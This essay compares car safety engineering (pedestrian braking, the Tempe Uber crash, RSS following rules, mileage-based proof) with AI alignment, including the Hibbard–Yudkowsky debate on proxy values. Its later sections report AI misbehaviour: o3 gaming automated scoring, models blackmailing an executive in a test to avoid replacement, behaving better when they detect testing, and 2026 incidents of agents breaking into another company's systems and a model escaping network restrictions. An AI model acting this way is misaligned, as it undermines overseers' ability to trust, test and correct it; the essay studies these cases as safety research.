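In 2025 one online sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, based partly on a list of failed predictions. Driverless car companies had promised that full autonomy would be widespread long before 2025, and General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, no longer existed. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025.

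These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates from people who build AI, but they can't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. A standard rule for estimating a chance from past cases adds one success and one failure to the record. If twenty out of twenty such forecasts had failed, the rule would give the next one a chance of 1 in 22, or about 5%. An estimate of 0.1% would require nearly a thousand failures in a row. The sceptic had other arguments, including the poor performance of AI agents at the time, but that evidence has quickly become outdated.

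How far off a prediction was also matters. Amodei's date was wrong for code in general, but Anthropic's own share had passed 80% eight months after his deadline. One person who replied to the sceptic asked how a description of 2025's language models would have sounded in 2018, when the approach was little more than a couple of research papers. Most people would have called it absurd. A list of only the optimists' mistakes leaves out such surprises.

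### When cost or liability holds a product back

A narrow product can also lag for reasons that have little to do with the machine's abilities. Waymo has to buy cars and sensors, build depots, test its software in each new city and satisfy local regulators. Its driverless cars drove about 50 million miles from April through June 2026, more than in all of 2024. Even at that pace, they would drive only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive in a year, and much of that gap is due to the money and time that expansion takes.

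Liability slows deployment further. A driver who causes a crash usually takes the blame alone, but a robotaxi company is responsible for every car it runs, and a single incident can put it out of business. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company's average crash rate can't be inferred from one crash, but a good record elsewhere would not have saved either programme. Investigators are now examining a Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and repeated violations around school buses, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Carmakers similarly cite the risk of sudden false braking in their dispute over the American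 pedestrian braking rule.

Researchers could separate these causes by removing them one at a time. They could give a general model a recording of the junction where the Waymo lost sight of the police officer, allow it as much time and computing as it needed, and ask what the car should do. If its answer was that the car should keep waiting, and it did equally well on many other rare scenes, the remaining obstacles to driving would be mostly speed, cost and integration with the car. The difficulty of driving would then be a poor reason to think AGI is far off. If the model kept making the car's mistake, Brooks would have much better evidence for his view than the slow spread of robotaxis.

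## Detecting a person and acting for that person's good

The LessWrong remark that the Volvo seemed to identify humans and behave nicely towards them combines four things that a machine could have separately:

1. It responds to a proxy for a person, meaning something measurable that usually accompanies a person, such as a human-shaped outline.
2. It has a concept of a person, which lets it recognise people in unfamiliar forms and draw conclusions about them.
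3. It has a goal that concerns persons, so it chooses actions according to what they will do to people.
4. It knows what is good for a person.

A mosquito finds people by their breath and warmth, without any concept of a person. A con artist understands people well and often knows what would be good for them, but has other goals. A toddler who offers sweets to a parent with a stomach bug wants to help but doesn't know what would help.

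A PAEB system clearly responds to a proxy. Its category "pedestrian" also functions a little like a concept, because the software can predict that a detected person may step into the road. There would be better evidence of a concept if the system could reach the same conclusion from very different clues. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars expects a child to follow, before seeing any part of the child.

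An engineer could test whether a system has a goal that concerns people by blocking its usual action and seeing whether it tries another, as a driver whose brakes failed would steer away or sound the horn. A better test would give the system a way to remove the detection without helping the pedestrian, such as switching off the camera. A system whose goal was to keep people safe would leave the camera on, while one whose goal was to have no pedestrians on its list would switch it off. A PAEB system never has this choice. The goal of protecting people belongs to its engineers, who gave the software a rule for when to brake.

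When avoiding a collision is not enough, it matters to know what is good for the person. Someone lying injured in the road needs the car to stop, and then an ambulance.

### From mannequins to uploaded people

Track tests of pedestrian braking use mannequins, so they measure how a car responds to a stand-in for a person. Braking for a mannequin in the road is sensible, since a driver who isn't sure whether it's a person should stop. But a car that could tell mannequins from people, and drove through the mannequins, would fail the tests without being any more dangerous to people. Conversely, a car with software tuned to the mannequins could pass and still protect people poorly, as the results with reflective clothing suggest.

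A life-sized photograph of a person on the side of a bus also has a pedestrian's outline. Software can reject it because it is flat or moves with the bus, while a human driver rejects it because they know what advertisements are.

A detector may make the opposite error with someone in a wheelchair. They are lower and wider than a person on foot and their legs aren't walking, so the detector may give them a lower score, although they matter just as much. Engineers can improve this by training the detector on more pictures of people in wheelchairs. That gives the car a better proxy, which may be enough, but the next unfamiliar shape could cause the same problem.

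A pedestrian detector will usually miss a person inside another car, because bodywork and glass largely hide them. The braking system still protects that person because it also detects vehicles, but it would brake just as hard for an empty car. A driver who cared about people and had to hit one of two cars would choose the empty one.

A car does not need to detect an unborn child separately, because avoiding the mother also protects the child. The makers of a system that advises a maternity hospital, however, might need an opinion on when a person begins. An uploaded person, a hypothetical mind copied from a brain and run on a computer, would have no human outline to detect, so better cameras could not settle whether it is a person.

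In his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned to tell living people from dead ones using pictures from ancient Greece. The AI could not work out from those pictures whether it was murder to end life support for Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose case led to a legal battle. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the moral questions in her case had no influence on how anyone would label the pictures.

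### What Uber's software did in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) reported that the software did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The report lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

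| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
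| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about four metres in three seconds, roughly the width of one lane, so even a short record would have shown her moving towards the car's path.

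Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it might have predicted that she would cross if it had kept the label and measured her speed for long enough. People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in such places. The company used motorised dummies to train its human operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they met them routinely on the road.

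The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if braking within set limits would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had started braking as hard as the road allowed at 1.2 seconds, and the brakes had taken half a second to act, it would have hit her at about 27 mph.

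The crash had causes beyond the software's errors. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

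Even so, the car could have saved her without a good concept of a person, because any object that keeps moving towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the limit of Volvo's pedestrian braking, so real performance might have been worse. But a simple braking rule could well have protected her better than software designed to work out what each road user was doing.

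Uber then changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, to treat jaywalking as a pedestrian's possible goal, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the crash. The changes didn't give the car any concern for people, but it had so few possible actions that it was enough for the engineers to be concerned and give it better rules.

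### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's smiling shapes

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed basing a machine's values on its ability to recognize people. In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky (2006) quotes in an email, Hibbard wrote that intelligent machines should be guided by emotions rather than constrained by laws. The most important emotion would be unconditional love for all humans.

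Hibbard wanted to start with fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result of this learning permanently into more intelligent machines as their values. Those machines would be rewarded for behaviour that made people happy and discouraged from behaviour that made them unhappy. They would also learn to predict future happiness, so they could account for an action's later effects.

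Yudkowsky thought such a machine would find an easier way to get its reward. In a 2003 message quoted by Hibbard (2003), he wrote that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the recogniser, as would vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins. In a 2006 book chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would end up covered with microscopic smiley faces. He classed this as a technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes him as saying that in such a failure, code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does.

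His argument relies on the fact that many concepts can fit the same examples. Suppose images differ in only three yes-or-no features. There are then 2³ = 8 possible images, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. If people label five of the images, the other three could each go either way, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 divisions still fit every label. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and no training set could cover more than a vanishingly small fraction of them.

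The learning method therefore has to choose among concepts that fit the labels equally well. One may include only human smiles, and another may also include microscopic smiley faces. If the training pictures show only people, cats, boats and cars, the labels don't favour the concept Hibbard wanted.

Yudkowsky told a well-known story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, though he said he had never found its source and it might not be true. The network classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

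He also argued that even a perfect smile recogniser would not be enough. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but if it became much more powerful, it could force their faces into permanent smiles. The programmers would have seen it behave well until then, and their few frowns would then count for little against an enormous number of artificial smiles.

### Why a search finds the recogniser's mistakes

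A braking system can brake or keep going, and neither action produces more mannequins for its detector to mistake for people. The detector therefore only needs to be right often enough about the things that turn up on roads. Hibbard's machine would look for actions that made its recogniser report more happiness, so the recogniser would also have to be right about everything the machine could bring about.

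Suppose one plan in a million would produce something that the recogniser rated as extreme happiness and that people would hate. If the machine considers n plans at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad in this way is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

Suppose a machine wrongly gives its highest score to one harmful plan in every million it considers. The chance that a search includes at least one such plan is about 1 in 10,000 with 100 plans and 99.995% with ten million. A machine that always carries out the plan with the highest score will then choose a harmful one, if it can carry it out. A detector with the same error rate on ordinary roads does harm in only about one case in a million, but a large enough search can make the error the machine's usual behaviour.

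In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured a milder form of this. They used one large model as a stand-in for a human judge and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then adjusted a language model to get high scores from the smaller models. The large model's ratings rose at first, but then fell as the adjustment continued, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The scores and ratings diverged less when the imitating models were larger or had been trained on more ratings.

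This result supports Yudkowsky's claim that a proxy can work well at first and then fail under stronger optimisation. It also gives Hibbard some support, because better recognisers delayed the failure. Developers can also limit the machine's options, penalise unfamiliar plans, have people check plans before the machine acts, or keep correcting the recogniser. These protections become less reliable if the machine can find plans that people do not understand or can prevent people from correcting it.

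### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought the smiley-face example was absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Even simple neural networks could learn the difference. In a June 2006 email to Yudkowsky, he also pointed out that he had never said his machines would use the kind of network in the tank story.

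Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart was easy, because any program can detect that two different pictures have different pixels. The program still has to sort the pictures into categories, and the right boundary between them depends on what people want. A superintelligent machine might be able to tell a smiley face from a person and still receive its reward for producing smiley faces.

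Yudkowsky is right about this, but his smiley-face example made his case look weaker than it was. A commenter on *Magical Categories* called it one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen, and suggested instead a machine that drugged the water supply to make everyone content. That example is much harder for Hibbard to dismiss, because real people would be smiling and a recogniser could classify every face correctly while the machine did something most of us would consider terrible.

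By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In 2004 he wrote that building a fixed recogniser into a machine was less safe than letting the recogniser keep learning. One process would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded according to those humans' happiness. In a later email, Hibbard argued that people agree about most categories, for example that a microscopic smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn what they meant.

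Continued learning would let people correct mistakes after the machine had left its training conditions. Hibbard also had future people in mind, since a machine that kept learning could still recognise humans who took on other physical forms, such as the uploaded person. But his design is partly circular, because the machine's current idea of a human determines whose agreement counts. If that idea drifted to include devices that said "yes", the devices would confirm the mistake. Yudkowsky predicted something like this, with tiny speakers that praised the machine's definition of happiness.

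Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design, which he described in another email. The machine would treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across people rather than add it up, to remove the incentive to create as many happy people as possible. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness and work out what made each person happy in the long term.

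These changes are sensible, and considering long-term happiness might rule out some drugs. Yudkowsky compared them to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic and didn't examine them one by one. He objected that each change deals with a failure somebody has already imagined, whereas a powerful search could find others. Hibbard thought that nobody could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, and that the best anyone could do was make friendliness more likely. He also said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligent machine from his 2001 article.

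### What language models changed

Language models provide evidence on whether a machine can learn what people mean by happiness, though nobody has built the machine that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about. A leading model can explain why a galaxy full of smiley faces would not make anyone happy and why a patient might refuse a treatment that would prolong their life. It can also set out both sides of the Schiavo case. It learned this from human writing and ratings, much as Hibbard expected.

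This counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that people underestimate how hard it is to learn such concepts from training data, and that Friendly AI would require something beyond learning from human-labelled examples. Most of the text used to train language models is unlabelled, but the models still learned from examples. Unfamiliar moral cases remain a problem. A model can repeat what people have said about uploaded minds, for example, but people have not agreed on an answer for it to learn.

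Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. "Caring" here means reliably choosing actions that are good for people, whether or not the machine has feelings. Rob Bensinger argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that a superintelligent machine would presumably understand human values, but its programmers would have to give it goals much earlier, when it might be good at programming and still poor at understanding people. Once it understood more, it would have no reason to replace those goals.

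Language models have partly reversed this order, because they learn about people from text before developers train them to behave well. Developers can ask for honesty or kindness from a model that has already learned what those words mean. This is easier than programming a definition of kindness into a machine that has learned nothing about people. But the later training still rewards observable behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

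XiXiDu, who had compared the Singularity Institute with Mobileye, raised a different objection in 2013. He argued that each generation of software had become better both at understanding what people meant and at doing it, and he asked when a new generation would become superhumanly good at understanding but catastrophically worse at doing. He also argued that a machine that made gross errors about its instructions would probably make similar errors in any plan to overpower people.

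One reply to XiXiDu was that no existing software cared about what its users wanted, so extending the trend proved nothing. That dismissed the trend too quickly, since a steady record of useful behaviour is some evidence about the next system. XiXiDu also turned out to be largely right about ordinary use, where newer language models generally understand and carry out requests better. But a model that understands its instructions may still do something else if its training rewarded different behaviour.

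### Whether models act on the values they describe

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The failure resembles the one Yudkowsky predicted for Hibbard's proposal, since users' approval was a poor proxy for what was good for them. People noticed the mistake quickly and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as Hibbard would have hoped.

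In June 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported a clearer gap between understanding and action. It gave OpenAI's o3 model programming tasks that were scored automatically. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in all 21 attempts. Yet it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, so ignorance of those intentions doesn't explain its behaviour. The rate was far lower on most of METR's other tasks.

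The same month, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in more serious conflicts. In one invented scenario, a model managed a company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

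The scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 96% therefore does not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in practice. But the experiment shows that a model can state a moral objection to an action and still carry it out, so knowing about human welfare does not guarantee good behaviour.

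In an experiment published in Nature in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without any obvious loss of knowledge. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no harmful answers. The training did not have this broad effect when the examples said the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

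Training can also bring behaviour closer to stated values. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, reported on models trained to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. On their tests, o3's rate of secretly breaking rules or withholding information fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers thought this might explain part of the improvement.

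The same problem affects other tests. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers increasingly have to check whether a language model behaves differently because it is being tested. Engineers don't have this problem with a braking system, which responds to a mannequin in the same way whether or not anybody is testing it.

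## What the safety engineering of cars says about the safety of general systems

XiXiDu asked whether Yudkowsky could have produced Mobileye's pedestrian detector, "let alone friendliness". Those last three words contain an argument about how much work safety takes:

1. Mobileye needed 200 people and eleven years to get one safety function into a production car.
2. Making a general system safe is the same sort of work, with far more functions to cover.
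3. So safe AGI will take far more people and years than Mobileye needed.

If anything, 200 people was an underestimate. Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for about $15 billion, and by the end of 2024 the company had nearly 4,000 employees and spent about $1 billion a year on research and development. Pedestrian braking still doesn't work dependably at night. But headcount mostly depends on what a company decides to do and can pay for, and many of the new employees designed chips, made maps or worked on driverless cars, so the twentyfold growth doesn't mean that pedestrian detection turned out to be twenty times harder.

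The size of a team indicates little about how broad its system is. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 has 31 authors. They could build on published methods and had a great deal of computing power, but they did not need a new team for each task the model could attempt.

Premise 2 looks weak even on the Institute's own view. In the 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky whether he would put a broad vision module from Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the module made no decisions about what to do. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about the parts that let a system modify itself. On this view, a Friendly AI project might buy Mobileye's detector as a component, but it would still have to make those other parts safe.

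### Capability, reliability and proof

Developing a braking system involves making it capable, making it reliable and proving that it is reliable, and the effort each takes grows in a different way. A detector is capable if it can detect a pedestrian at all. It is reliable if it still does so when the pedestrian is a child or wears dark clothes, or when the road is wet. Proof is evidence that would convince a sceptical regulator that the detector is reliable.

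Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon on a one-line fix that halves a car's rate of fatal errors. The fix doubles the car's reliability but hardly changes its capability. Test drivers now need to cover about twice as many miles to confirm the new rate, because fatal errors are half as common, and the required mileage keeps growing as the car gets more reliable.

The work is divided differently for general models. Training on broad data gave them many capabilities at once, so each task took little work. Their reliability has improved more slowly, and for many tasks nobody has agreed on what would count as proof of it. Mobileye's 200 people worked on capability, reliability and proof in unknown proportions, so the headcount doesn't show how much work a general system will need on any one of them.

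### A driving rule with a proof

Proving that a car is safe is easier if people first agree on what it must do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a specification called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which Shashua had co-founded. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way when others fail to give it. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

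The rule about hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

distance = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds.
- b is the least it will then brake.
- B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last term is the distance the front car travels while braking to a stop.

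Two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, or about 45 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the other values, so these are only illustrations: a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 5 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front one. The safe following distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. With a response time of one second, it would be 44 metres.

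The proof that this distance is enough starts with the rear car at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must brake at least as hard as b after time t. The formula sets the minimum gap to leave exactly enough room for this, so the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not start until the gap is safe, and then the same reasoning applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of such rules, including for two cars approaching each other in the same lane, where both have to brake.

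The proof depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes harder than B, the cars may collide. Raising B makes the assumption safer but requires the rear car to keep a longer distance. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the distance in the example grows to 54 metres. Few drivers would leave that gap in city traffic, and other cars would keep filling it.

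The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guarantees only that a car following the rules will not cause a crash. The car could still be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it.

The rules also assume that the car knows where everything is, so separate evidence is needed that the sensors work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed independent sensing systems, each able to detect an object without the others, and said that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check them. If one system makes no dangerous errors in 100,000 hours, we can be about 95% confident that it averages fewer than 3 per 100,000 hours. If two systems fail independently at that rate, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 0.00003 × 0.00003, or about one in a billion.

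But sensors often fail for related reasons, such as heavy rain or an object missing from the training data. If one in a thousand of the first system's errors coincided with an error by the second, the joint rate would be about 30 times the target.

### Three standards for what can go wrong

ISO 26262, an international standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, covers faults such as a broken sensor wire or a programming bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The ratings determine a safety level from A to D, and D requires the strictest development and testing.

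A car can meet this standard and still drive badly. When the Honda in the IIHS tests failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips, every component may well have been working as designed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained in 2017 that no standard covered the driving decisions of a car whose hardware and software had no faults.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the design cannot cope with some situation or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict its use, and keep searching for conditions they haven't thought of. The one-second braking delay in Uber's test car is a hazard of this kind, since the software did what its designers intended.

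UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case rather than reach a set score on a driving test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Independent assessors then look for gaps in it.

For pedestrian braking, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 45 mph. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the system detects adults at night, with track tests as evidence. An assessor might point out that the dummies in those tests all wore black shirts and blue trousers. The manufacturer would then have to test other clothing or make a weaker claim.

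### Where 275 million miles comes from

The obvious way to prove that a driverless car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 0.0000000109.

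Suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous as that. Its chance of covering one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When this chance has fallen to 5%, a perfect record would be surprising for such a dangerous car, so we can be 95% confident that the car is safer:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to test whether their death rate is as low as that of human drivers. The same test for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without a reported injury, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. This is why Waymo can already compare its injury rate with that of human drivers but not its death rate.

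Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and at their recent pace they must have passed 275 million about a week later. But the calculation requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Later that year a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another driver hit him.

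With two deaths, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 578 million miles. If two is the full count, cars as dangerous as the average human driver would have two or fewer deaths over Waymo's distance about 43% of the time. So the record is consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers, but it can't establish this for deaths. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

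The formula counts every death, whoever was to blame, but under RSS, a stationary car that someone else hits has broken no rule. Regulators need evidence on both deaths and rule-breaking, since a car that never breaks a rule could still confuse other drivers into crashing.

Estimating a death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism largely does not apply to Kalra and Paddock, who used that distribution only when they expected more than 30 failures and did not use it to calculate the 275 million miles.

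Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer than people, and estimated that showing this would require 30 billion miles of driving. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, that would take 150 years. They added that the count would have to restart after any change to the planning software. This is too strict, because a small change leaves most of the car's behaviour as it was, but nobody can say exactly how many of the old miles still count. Simulation does not fully solve the problem, because a simulator may predict one version's crash rate perfectly and still miss some odd new behaviour in the next version that confuses human drivers.

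### What a general system changes

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. To be 95% confident that fewer than one task in a million ends in a serious unauthorised action, a developer needs about three million tasks without one. Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because many copies can run at once, so this might take days rather than years. But it is harder to ensure that the result is as good evidence of safety as it would be for a car.

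A driving system works in a bounded domain and can do little except steer, brake and accelerate. In the 2013 conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared Friendly AI to autopilots and Mars probes, whose builders design for safety from the start. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover benefits from a very restricted environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Muehlhauser agreed and concluded that a superintelligence would take a lot more work. An agent that can write programs and use the internet has no obvious boundary, though its developers can create one with a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach.

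Boundaries are burdensome, however. *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that OpenAI decided in October to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify this for a company that did it alone.

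RSS was possible because courts had spent a long time working out what careful driving means. Nobody has an equally detailed account of what is good for people in general. One participant in the forum discussion of *New article from Oren Etzioni* said that driverless cars were "not an alignment-complete problem", meaning that engineers could solve driving without working out everything people might want from an AI. The participant thought car makers still had to solve a limited version of AI safety, because their systems must cope with objects that fit none of their categories. What they learn about handling such objects should also apply to general systems.

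Some rules for general systems can also be nearly as exact as a car's following distance. Engineers can enforce and test a rule such as "No connection to any computer outside this list". "Do not exceed what the user would have authorised" is much harder to specify, because users rarely say what they would have authorised.

Track tests and road miles are informative because the next mile resembles the previous ones. Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning for independent trials. After a thousand good draws from a well-mixed barrel, he would put the chance of a bad draw next at less than one in a thousand. But he argued that ten thousand successes in simulation followed by one attempt in the real world were not draws from the same barrel, and that a superintelligence would face choices that no weaker system had faced. Steinhardt replied that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before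 would function too badly to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are what worked before, and that they cope poorly with modern inventions such as high-fructose corn syrup.

A capable system must be fairly robust to get anything done, as Steinhardt says, but being robust at achieving goals does not ensure that those goals stay acceptable in new conditions.

Measuring driving safety also relies on failures that society can survive. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, which is enough to measure a death rate. Nobody could measure the rate of a catastrophe that ended civilisation, since it could happen only once. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its chance was below one in a thousand per year would take about 3,000 years without one. Evidence about the risk of such a catastrophe has to come from smaller failures and from understanding how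 they could grow into larger ones.

Some cars have behaved better during tests than on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had written the software to do this, and researchers discovered it by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. If a model also behaves better when it recognises a test, three million test runs without a failure would show little about how it behaves when it detects no test.

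### Correction after failure, and the incidents of 2026

Car makers can recall a car and change its software after a failure. Karnofsky feared that the Institute's plan would not allow this kind of correction. Developers of general models have so far worked more like car makers. They test a model inside the company, release it to more people in stages, and correct it as problems appear.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such correction, similar to Uber's after Tempe. During limited use by employees, a model that could work on a task for a long time took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. It reported that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour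 in use.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. That month, its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorization during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run while it collected more evidence of good behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for these steps, early evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk.

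On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It later built a control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

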